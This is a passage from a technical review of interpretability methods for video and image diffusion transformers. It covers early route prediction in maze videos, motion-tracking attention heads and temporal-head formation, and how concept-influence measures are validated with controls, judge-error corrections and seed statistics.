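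With the same shift, the sensitive period that Wang and colleagues found would run from t ≈ 0.88 to 0.77. One paper's "middle" steps and the other's "early" steps would then both fall in the noisiest quarter of denoising time, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks from the step numbers.

A similarity of 93% also leaves room for a second candidate. Suppose the early prediction contains the final route plus a fainter elf on another route, with no cells in common. If the second route has r times as much motion as the first, then

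C = 1/√(1 + r²)

which is 0.93 for r = 0.4. Two equally strong routes would still give 0.71, so the average could also come from a mixture in which three quarters of the runs show one route and a quarter show two. And because the counts add up all the frames, the measure shows where the elf walks but not in which order.

Restarts give stronger evidence. Newman and colleagues took the clean prediction at a chosen step, added fresh noise at that step's level, and finished the run five times. Routes from the same prediction differed by at most 25%, whereas routes from different seeds differed by 68%. The paper's text defines this difference as 1 − C, but a caption describes it as the overlap between routes, so it is hard to compare directly with the 93%. If most early predictions had contained two equally strong routes, the fresh noise should have led to different routes more often. Routes did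 differ more after earlier restarts and in larger mazes, so part of the route was still undecided in those cases.

### Screening seeds before finishing them

If the route is visible at step 5, there is no need to run the remaining 35 steps for a seed whose elf is heading into a lake. Newman and colleagues therefore start many seeds and finish only the best. Their method is similar to the one Guo and colleagues used for images, except that it scores decoded clean predictions instead of activations. With a budget of 400 network evaluations, they can run ten seeds for all 40 steps, or run 66 seeds for five steps each and finish the best two.

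The score needs no trained model, only the positions of the elf, the goal and the obstacles:

score = 1 − (final distance to goal)/(starting distance to goal) − 0.5λ

where λ is the fraction of frames in which the elf is on an obstacle. An elf that starts six cells away, ends two cells away and spends a tenth of the clip on a lake scores 1 − 0.33 − 0.05 = 0.62. The early scores separated seeds that later succeeded from those that failed with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.95, depending on maze size.

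The table gives the percentage of Frozen Lake mazes that Wan2.2 solved in at least one of two finished clips.

| Method | Budget | 4×4 | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish every seed | 120 | 61.8 | 24.4 | 14.3 | 7.0 |
| Screen early | 120 | 88.2 | 42.3 | 16.9 | 8.5 |
| Finish every seed | 400 | 86.8 | 43.6 | 22.1 | 9.9 |
| Screen early | 400 | 98.7 | 55.1 | 33.8 | 19.7 |
| Screen early and chain clips | 1,200 | 98.7 | 88.5 | 46.8 | 22.5 |

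With decoding time included, screening reached a given accuracy 3.2 times as fast on 4×4 mazes but only 1.1 times as fast on 10×10 mazes. On larger mazes, screening worked better after 10 or 15 steps, which suggests that longer routes settle later. On HunyuanVideo-1.5, screening raised the success rate on 4×4 mazes from 38.2% to 51.3% at a budget of 80.

Screening can't help when no seed produces a solution. On 8×8 mazes, success fell steeply as routes got longer (correlation −0.81) but hardly depended on the number of lakes. Newman and colleagues therefore used the final frame of one clip as the first frame of the next (last row of the table). For routes of 10 to 13 steps, this raised success from 16% with screening alone to 67%, but took up to three times as much compute.

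When a maze required a long detour, the model often slid the gift towards the elf, even though the prompt prohibited changing the layout. This happened in 80% of the failures on 4×4 detour mazes. It resembles one part of a prompt dominating another.

### Search or averaging

*Memento* (2026), a paper on long tasks in video generation, cites both findings. They are partly compatible, because a model could represent several routes for a few denoising steps and settle on one soon afterwards. It is less clear whether the overlays show a search at all.

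Clean predictions are averages, so they will contain several faint elves whenever several routes are still possible. Wang and colleagues reply that ordinary uncertainty produces meaningless blur, whereas their candidates were coherent and suited the task. But if the possible clips show two valid routes, their average shows both. The walls stay sharp because the input picture fixes the maze, leaving only the elf uncertain. Wang and colleagues also found more candidates in the fine-tuned model than in general video models. Averaging could explain that too, if puzzle training teaches a model that only a few distinct outcomes are possible.

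*VBVR-Pro* (2026) reports the same kinds of overlay in another fine-tuned version of Wan2.2 and in a model that mixes text with still images. The second model draws several candidate paths in a single picture, so overlays don't depend on video.

Existing methods can test one difference between the accounts. If later steps evaluate the candidates, wrong answers should sometimes turn into right ones. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) decoded the intermediate states of four open-weight video models and labelled how the visible answer changed between steps. The table gives percentages for five of the six intervals examined.

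| Steps compared | Unrecognisable | Unchanged | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 69.2 | 17.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| 3 and 4 | 22.2 | 70.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| 4 and 10 | 6.8 | 69.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 23.1 |
| 10 and 20 | 0.0 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| 20 and 40 | 0.0 | 90.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.4 |

Answers still changed after step 4, in about a quarter of cases between steps 10 and 20. This is evidence against a general rule that models commit by step 5, although these tasks are more varied and mostly harder than a 4×4 maze. But the changes almost never led to a correct answer. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 117 runs, in which 0.9% is a single run. Changes rarely led to correct answers partly because the models rarely solved the tasks at all. Even so, the self-corrections that Wang and colleagues show look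 like exceptions, at least in models without puzzle fine-tuning.

The idea that a noisy state can hold many hypotheses has already influenced model design. *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (Qian, Chi and colleagues, 2026) adds a coarse plan of the whole clip to video models that generate one frame after another and so cannot revise an early mistake. It deliberately leaves the plan noisy so that the plan can keep several possibilities open. Average success on six kinds of puzzle rose from 34% to 60%. The gain shows that a plan of the whole clip helps, but a plan with only one route might also help.

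Comparing the two original papers would not settle the matter, because they differ in fine-tuning, tasks and measures, but a single experiment could distinguish between the two accounts. It would run Wan2.2, with and without puzzle fine-tuning, on mazes with two routes of equal length, one of them blocked near the end. Researchers would pause each run at every step, restart it many times with fresh noise, and count how often the elf takes each route. If Newman and colleagues are right, nearly all restarts of a given run from step 5 should take the same route. If the route stays undecided for longer, restarts should split between the two routes until some later step.

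The same runs would distinguish search from averaging. For an ideal denoiser, the average of x̂0 over all seeds is the same at every step:

average of E[x0 | x_t] over x_t = average of x0

If the open route has half the weight in the early predictions, averaged over seeds, it should appear in half the finished clips. If it appeared in 80% of them, later steps would have favoured the correct route in a way that averaging alone cannot explain. Researchers would have to run this test without guidance, because guided predictions are not averages. A poorly calibrated early prediction could also produce such a rise, so they would still need to erase one of the visible routes and check whether the outcome changes.

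### Heads that match points across frames

Decoded predictions show a motion only once it is visible, but attention between frames can show how a model links a point in one frame to its place in another. Jung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads*, examined CogVideoX, a video DiT, one attention head at a time. For each patch in one frame, they found the patch in another frame that received the most attention and recorded the displacement between the two. They compared these displacements with optical flow, a standard measurement of how pixels move. Displacements from heads that mainly attend across frames matched the real motion better than those from heads that mainly attend within a frame.

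They also adjusted the latent until these displacements matched those of a reference clip, and the new video then followed the reference motion. This links the heads' attention to motion in the output, although the intervention changed the latent, not the heads.

Corsetti, Giuliari and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free steering of video diffusion models for functional object interaction*, read such heads early in a run. Their prompts ask HunyuanVideo-1.5 to move one of several similar objects, such as the middle drawer of a cabinet. They score each head over the first 15% of denoising by multiplying three numbers:

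score = (share of patches that move) × (agreement between their directions) × (share that match distinct places)

The last factor filters out heads dominated by attention sinks. The method measures displacement from where a head matches a patch within the first frame. If a patch is really at column 10 in the first frame, but the head places it at column 11 there and at column 14 in a later frame, the displacement is 3 columns, not 4.

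This correction does not catch every false signal. Some high-scoring heads encode a constant positional bias and so point the same way in every scene. A head biased to the right would indicate rightward motion even for a drawer that slides left. In a single clip, such a head can look exactly like a motion head. Corsetti and colleagues therefore compared each head's directions across scenes, discarded heads whose agreement reached 0.9, and kept the ten best of the rest.

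When these heads predicted motion after 15% of denoising, the target moved in 61% of those clips, a modest gain over the 52% of all clips in which it moved. They caught 79% of the clips with motion but recognised only 47% of those without it. Direction was easier to predict. When the heads indicated a coherent motion, its direction differed from that in the generated clip by a median of 9.6°. The mean error was 35°, so a minority of readings were far off. The scene may account for part of the accuracy, since a drawer can slide only along one axis.

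Corsetti and colleagues ran an ablation to measure how much the choice of heads matters. They let the video change only in a region that grows from the target along the predicted direction, and scored how well the resulting 3D motion matched the true motion.

| Source of the direction | Score (F1) |
|---|---|
| Ten selected heads | 25.4 |
| All heads in the layers that contain them | 21.0 |
| All heads in the network | 21.4 |
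| None (the region grows equally in all directions) | 21.0 |

Reading whole layers was no better than having no direction. Averaging over heads, as DAAM does for images, may therefore hide motion that a few heads represent clearly.

### Motion-attentive maps

Displacements show how something moves but do not connect the movement to a word. Jun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps*, locate a word such as "walking" in both space and time. Like ConceptAttention, their method adds a concept token that reads from the video without changing it. It then works as follows:

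1. In each frame, find the video token whose query best matches the concept's key. For objects, this token fell on the right object 95% of the time.
2. Use that token in place of the word, and take the dot product of its attention output with that of every other token. Tokens with similar content light up.
3. For a motion word, use only the five heads in each selected layer whose outputs differ most between frames.
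4. Average the maps over the selected heads, layers and steps.

Comparing video tokens with one another avoids comparing text with video, and the map does not depend on which other concepts the user lists. The measure in the third step treats the tokens of each frame as a cluster:

separation = [B/(F − 1)] / [W/(P − F)]

B is the spread between the frames' averages, W is the spread within frames, F is the number of frames and P is the number of tokens. Among 1,500 maps from single heads in CogVideoX-2B, separation had a correlation of 0.60 with how well the map located the motion. Separation therefore explains about a third of the variation and is a rough guide. Frames could also differ because the camera moves or because a head encodes the frame's position in the clip.

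The main test used 504 real clips with noise added. OpenAI's o3-pro, a language model, rated the maps from 0 to 1 on five criteria. The table gives results for CogVideoX-5B.

| Method | Timing of the motion | Average of five criteria |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| New maps, all layers and heads | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Selected layers only | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Selected heads only | 0.34 | 0.47 |
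| Selected layers and heads | 0.48 | 0.62 |

Most of the improvement came from combining the two selections. The results for other models are harder to use because the paper lists identical ConceptAttention scores for HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX-2B on all five criteria, which may be a copying error. The paper also uses the same kind of rating to justify its choice of heads, so a bias in the judge could affect both that choice and the results. In a separate test against hand-labelled objects, which does not involve the judge, the maps reached an mIoU of 28.9, compared with 25.0 for ConceptAttention, but this test measures where objects are, not when they move.

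Jun and colleagues left out the earliest steps because the maps were too blurred, so their method can't show whether "walking" is readable at t = 0.97, where Newman and colleagues could already see the route.

### How temporal heads form during training

All these methods assume that a few heads specialise in relations between frames. Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, tracked how this comes about over nine training runs of Open-Sora, a video DiT that keeps attention within frames separate from attention across frames. The models had between 306 million and 1.03 billion parameters and learned from 16-frame clips. For each temporal head, the researchers measured how concentrated its attention is:

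concentration = 1 − H/log 16

where H is the entropy of the head's attention over the 16 frames. A head that attends to all frames equally scores 0, one that splits its attention evenly between two frames scores 0.75, and one that attends to a single frame scores 1.

In most runs, between about 4% and 13% of heads became markedly more concentrated. In one run of the 760-million-parameter model, concentration rose from 0.258 to 0.488 in 16 selected heads, while the average over all 448 heads fell from 0.252 to 0.110. Anyone who tracked only the average would have concluded that temporal attention was becoming more diffuse. The selected heads also began changing at different times, some after about 2,000 training steps and others after 60,000.

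Two attention patterns recurred in the 760-million-parameter runs. In one, each frame attends mostly to its neighbours, which could help link a moving object from frame to frame. In the other, each frame attends mostly to itself. Heads with this second pattern carry little information between frames, so a temporal head with concentrated attention is not necessarily a motion head. The ablation and correlation experiments by Ha and colleagues did not establish that the specialised heads affect video quality.

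Specialised heads appeared in the first block in every run, but the random seed affected which heads specialised. The overlap between runs was no greater than chance, so a list of motion heads for one model may not apply to a retrained copy with the same architecture. Corsetti and colleagues calibrate their heads once per model, using 75 annotated scenes. This variation between runs suggests that a new training run would require a new calibration.

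## How measures of concept influence are validated

Researchers need to test four things separately when validating a measure of concept influence: whether it predicts the finished output, whether intervening on what it identifies changes the output as predicted, whether it beats simple and random controls, and whether the result repeats with other seeds, wordings, judges and models. For example, a probe might use the activations at t = 0.9 to predict an 80% chance that the finished picture will contain a fox. The forecast could be good even if the model never uses the information the probe found. It could also come mostly from the prompt, or hold for one set of seeds and fail on the next.

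Some of the best evidence on how these tests go wrong comes from language models and from models that classify or describe images. It shows how the tests can go wrong in a diffusion transformer, but not how often they do.

### Predicting the finished output

To test a forecast, a researcher computes the measure partway through a run and compares it with the finished image, as Cui and colleagues did with early attention maps. As with the probes for image quality, some of the accuracy may come from differences in difficulty between prompts. Suppose two prompts ask for a fox, and the fox appears in 90% of images from one prompt but 30% from the other, which is more crowded. A forecast based only on each prompt's usual rate would reach an AUROC of 0.81 on equal numbers of images from both. Comparing seeds for the same prompt is a fairer test, and on that test the same forecast would score 0.5,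 which is chance.

### Changing the output as predicted

An intervention is most informative when the researcher predicts both what will change and what will stay the same. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) removed the information that individual attention heads take from the prompt's spatial words. For one head, this cut the share of correct spatial relations from 67% to 33%. The effect was negligible for the other heads. Removing the information that a different head takes from the object words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%.

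Mazur and colleagues also tested a prediction that an intervention in FLUX.1 [schnell] would not change the layout. They found text features for "left" and "right" and used prompts that put a red object on the left and a blue one on the right. Multiplying the "right" feature by 10 and the "left" feature by −10 moved the red object to the right half in 85% of images. They expected the opposite intervention to preserve the layout, since the red object was already on the left, and it did so in 97.5% of images.

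Their counting experiment had a less clear result. They amplified text features for different numerals in prompts that asked for five objects, and one annotator counted the generated objects without knowing which numeral had been amplified.

| Amplified numeral | Average number of objects |
|---|---|
| None | 5.31 |
| Three | 4.33 |
| Four | 5.49 |
| Five | 6.44 |
| Seven | 8.05 |

The features clearly affect the count, and larger numerals produce more objects. But amplifying "five" moved the average count away from five. Someone who checked only that the feature changes the number of objects might have concluded that it represents exactly five.

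Testing one component at a time can also miss what a group of components does together. In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) studied four video transformers that recognise actions and objects but do not generate video. They removed a random quarter of each model's 384 attention heads 3,000 times and ranked each head by the average loss of accuracy when it was missing. In one model, V-JEPA, removing the top quarter lowered accuracy on actions by 34.3 percentage points. Removing a set of heads that attend over short distances did more damage than removing the same number of top-ranked heads. If removing one head from FLUX.1 leaves the fox in place, other heads may have compensated.

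### Beating simple and random controls

A method can change the output as predicted and still be worse than a simpler one. AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, found that simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and that writing the request into the prompt worked much better still. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?*. They used user-tagged Stack Exchange posts to match features of existing SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 to topics. The features they selected steered almost as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. Part of the reason for the SAEs' poor results in AxBench was therefore how people chose and labelled the features.

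Jørgensen and Hansen chose each feature's strength on some instructions and scored it on others. This avoids the inflated gains in the steering benchmark of Xu and colleagues. Simple baselines have done well in diffusion transformers too, including the dense directions in that benchmark and the co-activation rule for choosing colour features in FLUX.1.

Maps need controls too, because a map can overlap an object by chance or because objects tend to be near the centre. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested attention maps from models that answer questions about chest X-rays. For the base version of MedGemma, the attention covered 0.037 of the box radiologists drew around the finding. It covered 0.042 of a shifted box and 0.052 of a random box further away, so the map located the finding no better than chance.

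Sadanandan and Behzadan hid each of 256 image patches in turn and recorded how much the answer changed. In MedGemma, patches that received more attention tended to affect the answer slightly less, with a rank correlation of −0.10. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had little influence for the attention map to explain. Sadanandan and Behzadan also ran two X-ray classifiers as positive controls. Their maps did favour the marked regions, which shows that the overlap measures can detect a good map.

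The same patch-by-patch test would work for a word map in FLUX.1. Researchers could block attention from one image patch at a time to the word "fox" and compare the resulting changes with the map.

An even simpler control is to replace the model's trained weights with random ones. If a map stays much the same, it cannot explain what the model learned. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision, can fail this test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) cites earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues that found saliency methods can be insensitive to a model's parameters or its training labels. Such a map can still trace an object because the edges are already in the picture. We could test ConceptAttention by randomizing FLUX.1's blocks one after another and checking whether the map for "fox" degrades.

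### Interventions outside the normal range

An intervention may change an image only because it puts the network into a state that never occurred in training. Mazur and colleagues varied the strength of their "left" and "right" intervention to see where this begins. At a multiplier of 3, the layout stayed the same in 98.8% of images. At 10, the red object usually moved as intended. At 30, 59 of 80 images were unrecognizable, and at 100, 74 of 80 were. The useful range was narrow, and a judge who could answer only "moved" or "not moved" might have counted some of the unrecognizable images as successes.

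The negative multipliers in the other experiments always push a feature outside its normal range, because a transcoder's ReLU never outputs a negative number. Reassuringly, some of those interventions still produced a clean image with only the intended change.

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement matters in a classifier for breast MRI scans. They hid patches in the order given by a saliency map and tracked the classifier's confidence. If the map is good, confidence should fall quickly, giving a small area under the curve. The table compares the order given by Grad-CAM, a common saliency method, with a random order.

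| What replaces a hidden patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 10 standard deviations below average | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.008 |
| White, 10 standard deviations above average | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| The scan's own darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Nothing (the network skips the patch) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

When patches were replaced with black, Grad-CAM looked hardly better than chance, probably because such extreme values disrupt the classifier wherever they appear. When the network skipped the patches instead, the same maps did far better than chance. The ranking of saliency methods also changed depending on how the patches were removed.

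Researchers face the same choice when they silence part of a diffusion transformer. Yang and colleagues replaced each removed head's output with its average over the training samples, which keeps that output near its usual range. Xu and colleagues scaled their interventions to the typical length of the activations at each denoising step, so that a strength of 0.15 has the same relative size at early and late steps. Even with this scaling, raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 in one example brought the dress no closer to the requested colour but nearly doubled the change in the rest of the picture.

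### Repeating the insertion study

Sammani and colleagues checked whether their insertion curves depend on the judge, the number of seeds or the wording of the prompt. They ran all three checks on SD 2.1, a U-Net.

Four vision-language models used as judges (Qwen2.5-VL in two sizes, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and SmolVLM-2B) produced closely matching curves for six animals. To choose the number of seeds, the researchers generated curves from 1,000 seeds, then repeatedly drew smaller samples to find the size at which the curves became stable. They settled on 100 because more seeds made few additional concepts stable. To test the effect of prompt wording, they had GPT-5 write four variants of a base prompt, such as "a visual depicting a park" for "a photo of a park". They did this for animals, handmade objects and common actions. Success rates shifted slightly, but the shape of the curves and the order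 of the insertion windows stayed the same.

These checks make it unlikely that the animal curves depend on one judge or one phrase. They give less support to the study's main comparisons, because neither the judge check nor the wording check included style, weather or accessories, and none of the checks used SD3.5 or FLUX.1 [dev], the models that seem to fix concepts earliest. Sammani and colleagues also compared the judges with one another rather than with human ratings, so an error shared by all four judges would not show up.

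### Errors in automatic judging

A judge can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of images with the concept that it labels correctly, and its specificity is the share of images without the concept that it labels correctly. If the true rate is p, the judge reports

reported rate = sensitivity · p + (1 − specificity) · (1 − p)

With 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, the expected reported rate is 0.15 + 0.75p, where p is the true rate. A reported rate of 50% therefore implies a true rate of 0.35/0.75, or about 47%.

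The correction matters more when the judge detects some concepts less reliably than others. Suppose it detects glasses in only 70% of the images that contain them, and wrongly reports them in 5% of the images that don't. Its reported rate then reaches 50% only when the true rate is 69%, which would make glasses seem to become fixed earlier than they do. Sammani and colleagues found that accessories can be added latest, so this error would have hidden part of their result rather than created it.

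Specificity may also vary along a single insertion curve. A very late switch barely changes the base image, in which the judge has already failed to find the concept, so false positives should be rare. An early switch produces a new picture, in which the judge can wrongly find the concept. If there are no false positives, a reported 50% from a judge with 90% sensitivity implies a true rate of 56% instead of 47%. Anyone correcting a curve should therefore estimate the error rates from hand-labelled images at several switching times.

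### Blind labelling of DifFRACT's interventions

Mazur and colleagues had people label 4,099 items from ten experiments on FLUX.1 [schnell]. Each item showed the prompt, the original image and the altered image generated from the same seed. The annotator answered one question by choosing from a fixed set of labels, and never saw which intervention had produced the altered image. Items appeared in random order within each experiment.

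Three people labelled five of the experiments, or 1,524 items, and the majority decided. Only one person labelled the other five, which include the colour experiment. To measure agreement, Mazur and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a κ of 1 means perfect agreement. Over the five experiments with three annotators, κ was between 0.71 and 0.80 for each pair. In individual experiments it ranged from 0.60 to 0.86.

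The vision-language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B then labelled the same items from the same instructions. The table compares it with the human annotators for six of the ten experiments. The last column gives the average agreement between pairs of human annotators, where there was more than one.

| Question | Model agrees with people | κ | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cat absent despite "without a cat"? | 99.7% | 0.99 | – |
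| Did suppression remove the cat? | 94% | 0.88 | 90% |
| Did the dog become a cat? | 88% | 0.82 | 85% |
| Did the object get the requested colour? | 88% | 0.76 | – |
| Did the reflection disappear, and is the surface intact? | 63% | 0.33 | – |
| Is the baseball bat still recognisable? | 49% | 0.34 | 79% |

The two questions with 88% agreement have different values of κ because chance agreement was about 33% for one and 50% for the other.

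The model labelled images reliably when the answer was clear, but poorly when an intervention left something ambiguous. People no longer recognised a baseball bat in 114 stick-like objects, but the model called 53 of them clear bats. Such errors are worse than a constant error because they affect the altered images more than the originals, which changes the measured effect. Every comparison kept its direction under the model's labels, but some effects were much smaller. When asked the question behind the colour results for FLUX.1 [dev] and SD3.5 Medium, the model agreed with the annotator on 88% of the FLUX.1 [schnell] images.

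### How many seeds and prompts are enough

With a perfect judge, a success rate would still vary from one set of seeds to another. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate. For an observed rate p in n seeds, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 12 successes in 20 seeds, the interval is (0.696 ± 0.235)/1.192, or about 39% to 78%. It contains both 50% and 70%, so 20 seeds are too few to tell which of the two crossings in the insertion study a step is closer to. For 60 successes in 100 seeds, the interval is 50.2% to 69.1%, which narrowly excludes both values.

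Insertion success for accessories in SD3.5 falls from 70% to 50% over about 4.5 of the 50 denoising steps. If the curve for a single accessory has the same slope, we can locate its crossing to within about two steps either way with 100 seeds, and to within four or five with 20 seeds. Correcting for the judge in the earlier example widens these ranges by a third, because the correction divides the reported rate by 0.75.

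More seeds do not make up for having few prompts. Images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, as the blue strawberries in DifFRACT's colour experiment did. If a study uses m seeds for each prompt and the outcomes for one prompt have a correlation r, N images are worth roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With eight prompts, 30 seeds each and r = 0.3, the 240 images are worth about 25. Yeung and colleagues allowed for this when they trained classifiers to identify the time of a prompt switch. They kept all four examples from a prompt pair on the same side of the split between training and test data, and resampled whole pairs to calculate their intervals.

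### Dictionaries that change between training runs

An SAE adds another source of variation, because its features depend on its own training as well as on the model. Suppose "red" is the direction (1, 0), "dress" is (0, 1), and a red dress has the activation (1, 1). One SAE can reconstruct this activation from "red" and "dress" features, and another from a single "red dress" feature. Both reconstructions are perfect, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose between the two SAEs. Someone looking for "red" will find it in the first SAE, but may conclude from the second that the model has no concept of "red".

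Lei and Yao's features for SDXL depended partly on the random seed, as did the language-model transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied. Jørgensen and Hansen also warn that a dictionary's features are not guaranteed to be complete.

Dictionary size also matters. In SD 1.5, Yeung and colleagues identified the time of a prompt switch with 51% accuracy using 1,920 features and 35% using 15,360, with the same number of features active. Their main result, 45%, used 3,840 features. This 16-point spread is larger than ReSAE's 13-point advantage over the dictionary they compared it with, although ReSAE scored higher at every size they tried. They trained one model per design, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

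Reconstruction and sparsity scores are also not enough to decide which dictionary to trust. Xu and colleagues cite SAEBench, a benchmark for language-model SAEs, in which improving these scores did not reliably improve performance on other tasks.

### Comparing measures on the same runs

Most measures in this field come from different prompts, models and noise levels, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree or measure different things. Yeung and colleagues made a partial comparison under shared conditions by testing four SAE designs on the same prompt switches in SD 1.5. They also included a baseline that used no dictionary, only the difference between the activations of the switched and unswitched runs.

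The plain-difference baseline identified the switch in 51% to 53% of cases and ReSAE in 45%, so the dictionary lost some of the timing information. On DiT-XL/2, ReSAE did better, with 80% compared with 68% for the baseline. Its features may have made the timing easier for a linear classifier to find.

Their result without a classifier shows why it helps to fix the analysis in advance. The analysis they had planned identified the switch in 36% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. The 60% they emphasise comes from a different way of choosing and weighting the five features. Both figures are above chance, but the 60% is more likely to fall in a new experiment.

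A fuller comparison could use FLUX.1 [dev] and SD3.5 Medium, with 40 prompt pairs and 100 seeds each. For every run, researchers would save the noisy latent at t = 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. They would apply five measures to these same states: the decoded clean prediction, a ConceptAttention map, a linear probe, SAE features and a DifFRACT graph, the last only on a smaller subset because of its computing time. They would choose features, layers and strengths using separate prompts.

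Each saved state would then have three outcomes to compare with the measures:

- whether the concept appears when the run finishes normally
- whether it appears or disappears after a prompt switch at that state
- how often it appears when the run restarts from that state with fresh noise.

On an evenly spaced schedule, the prompt switches for one model would take as much computation as 14,600 complete runs, on top of the 4,000 original runs. Interventions on activations would be the same size relative to the usual activations at that noise level, and random directions of equal size would serve as controls. People would label a sample of images from every condition to estimate the judge's errors. Much of the software already exists. *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for text-to-image models, surveys code for patching activations, training SAEs, drawing attention maps and viewing clean predictions.

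Measures of concept influence should not all agree, because a concept can be readable from the activations while later denoising steps can still change it. It would be more worrying if two probes or two dictionaries, trained on the same activations with different random seeds, disagreed about whether a concept such as a fox is present.
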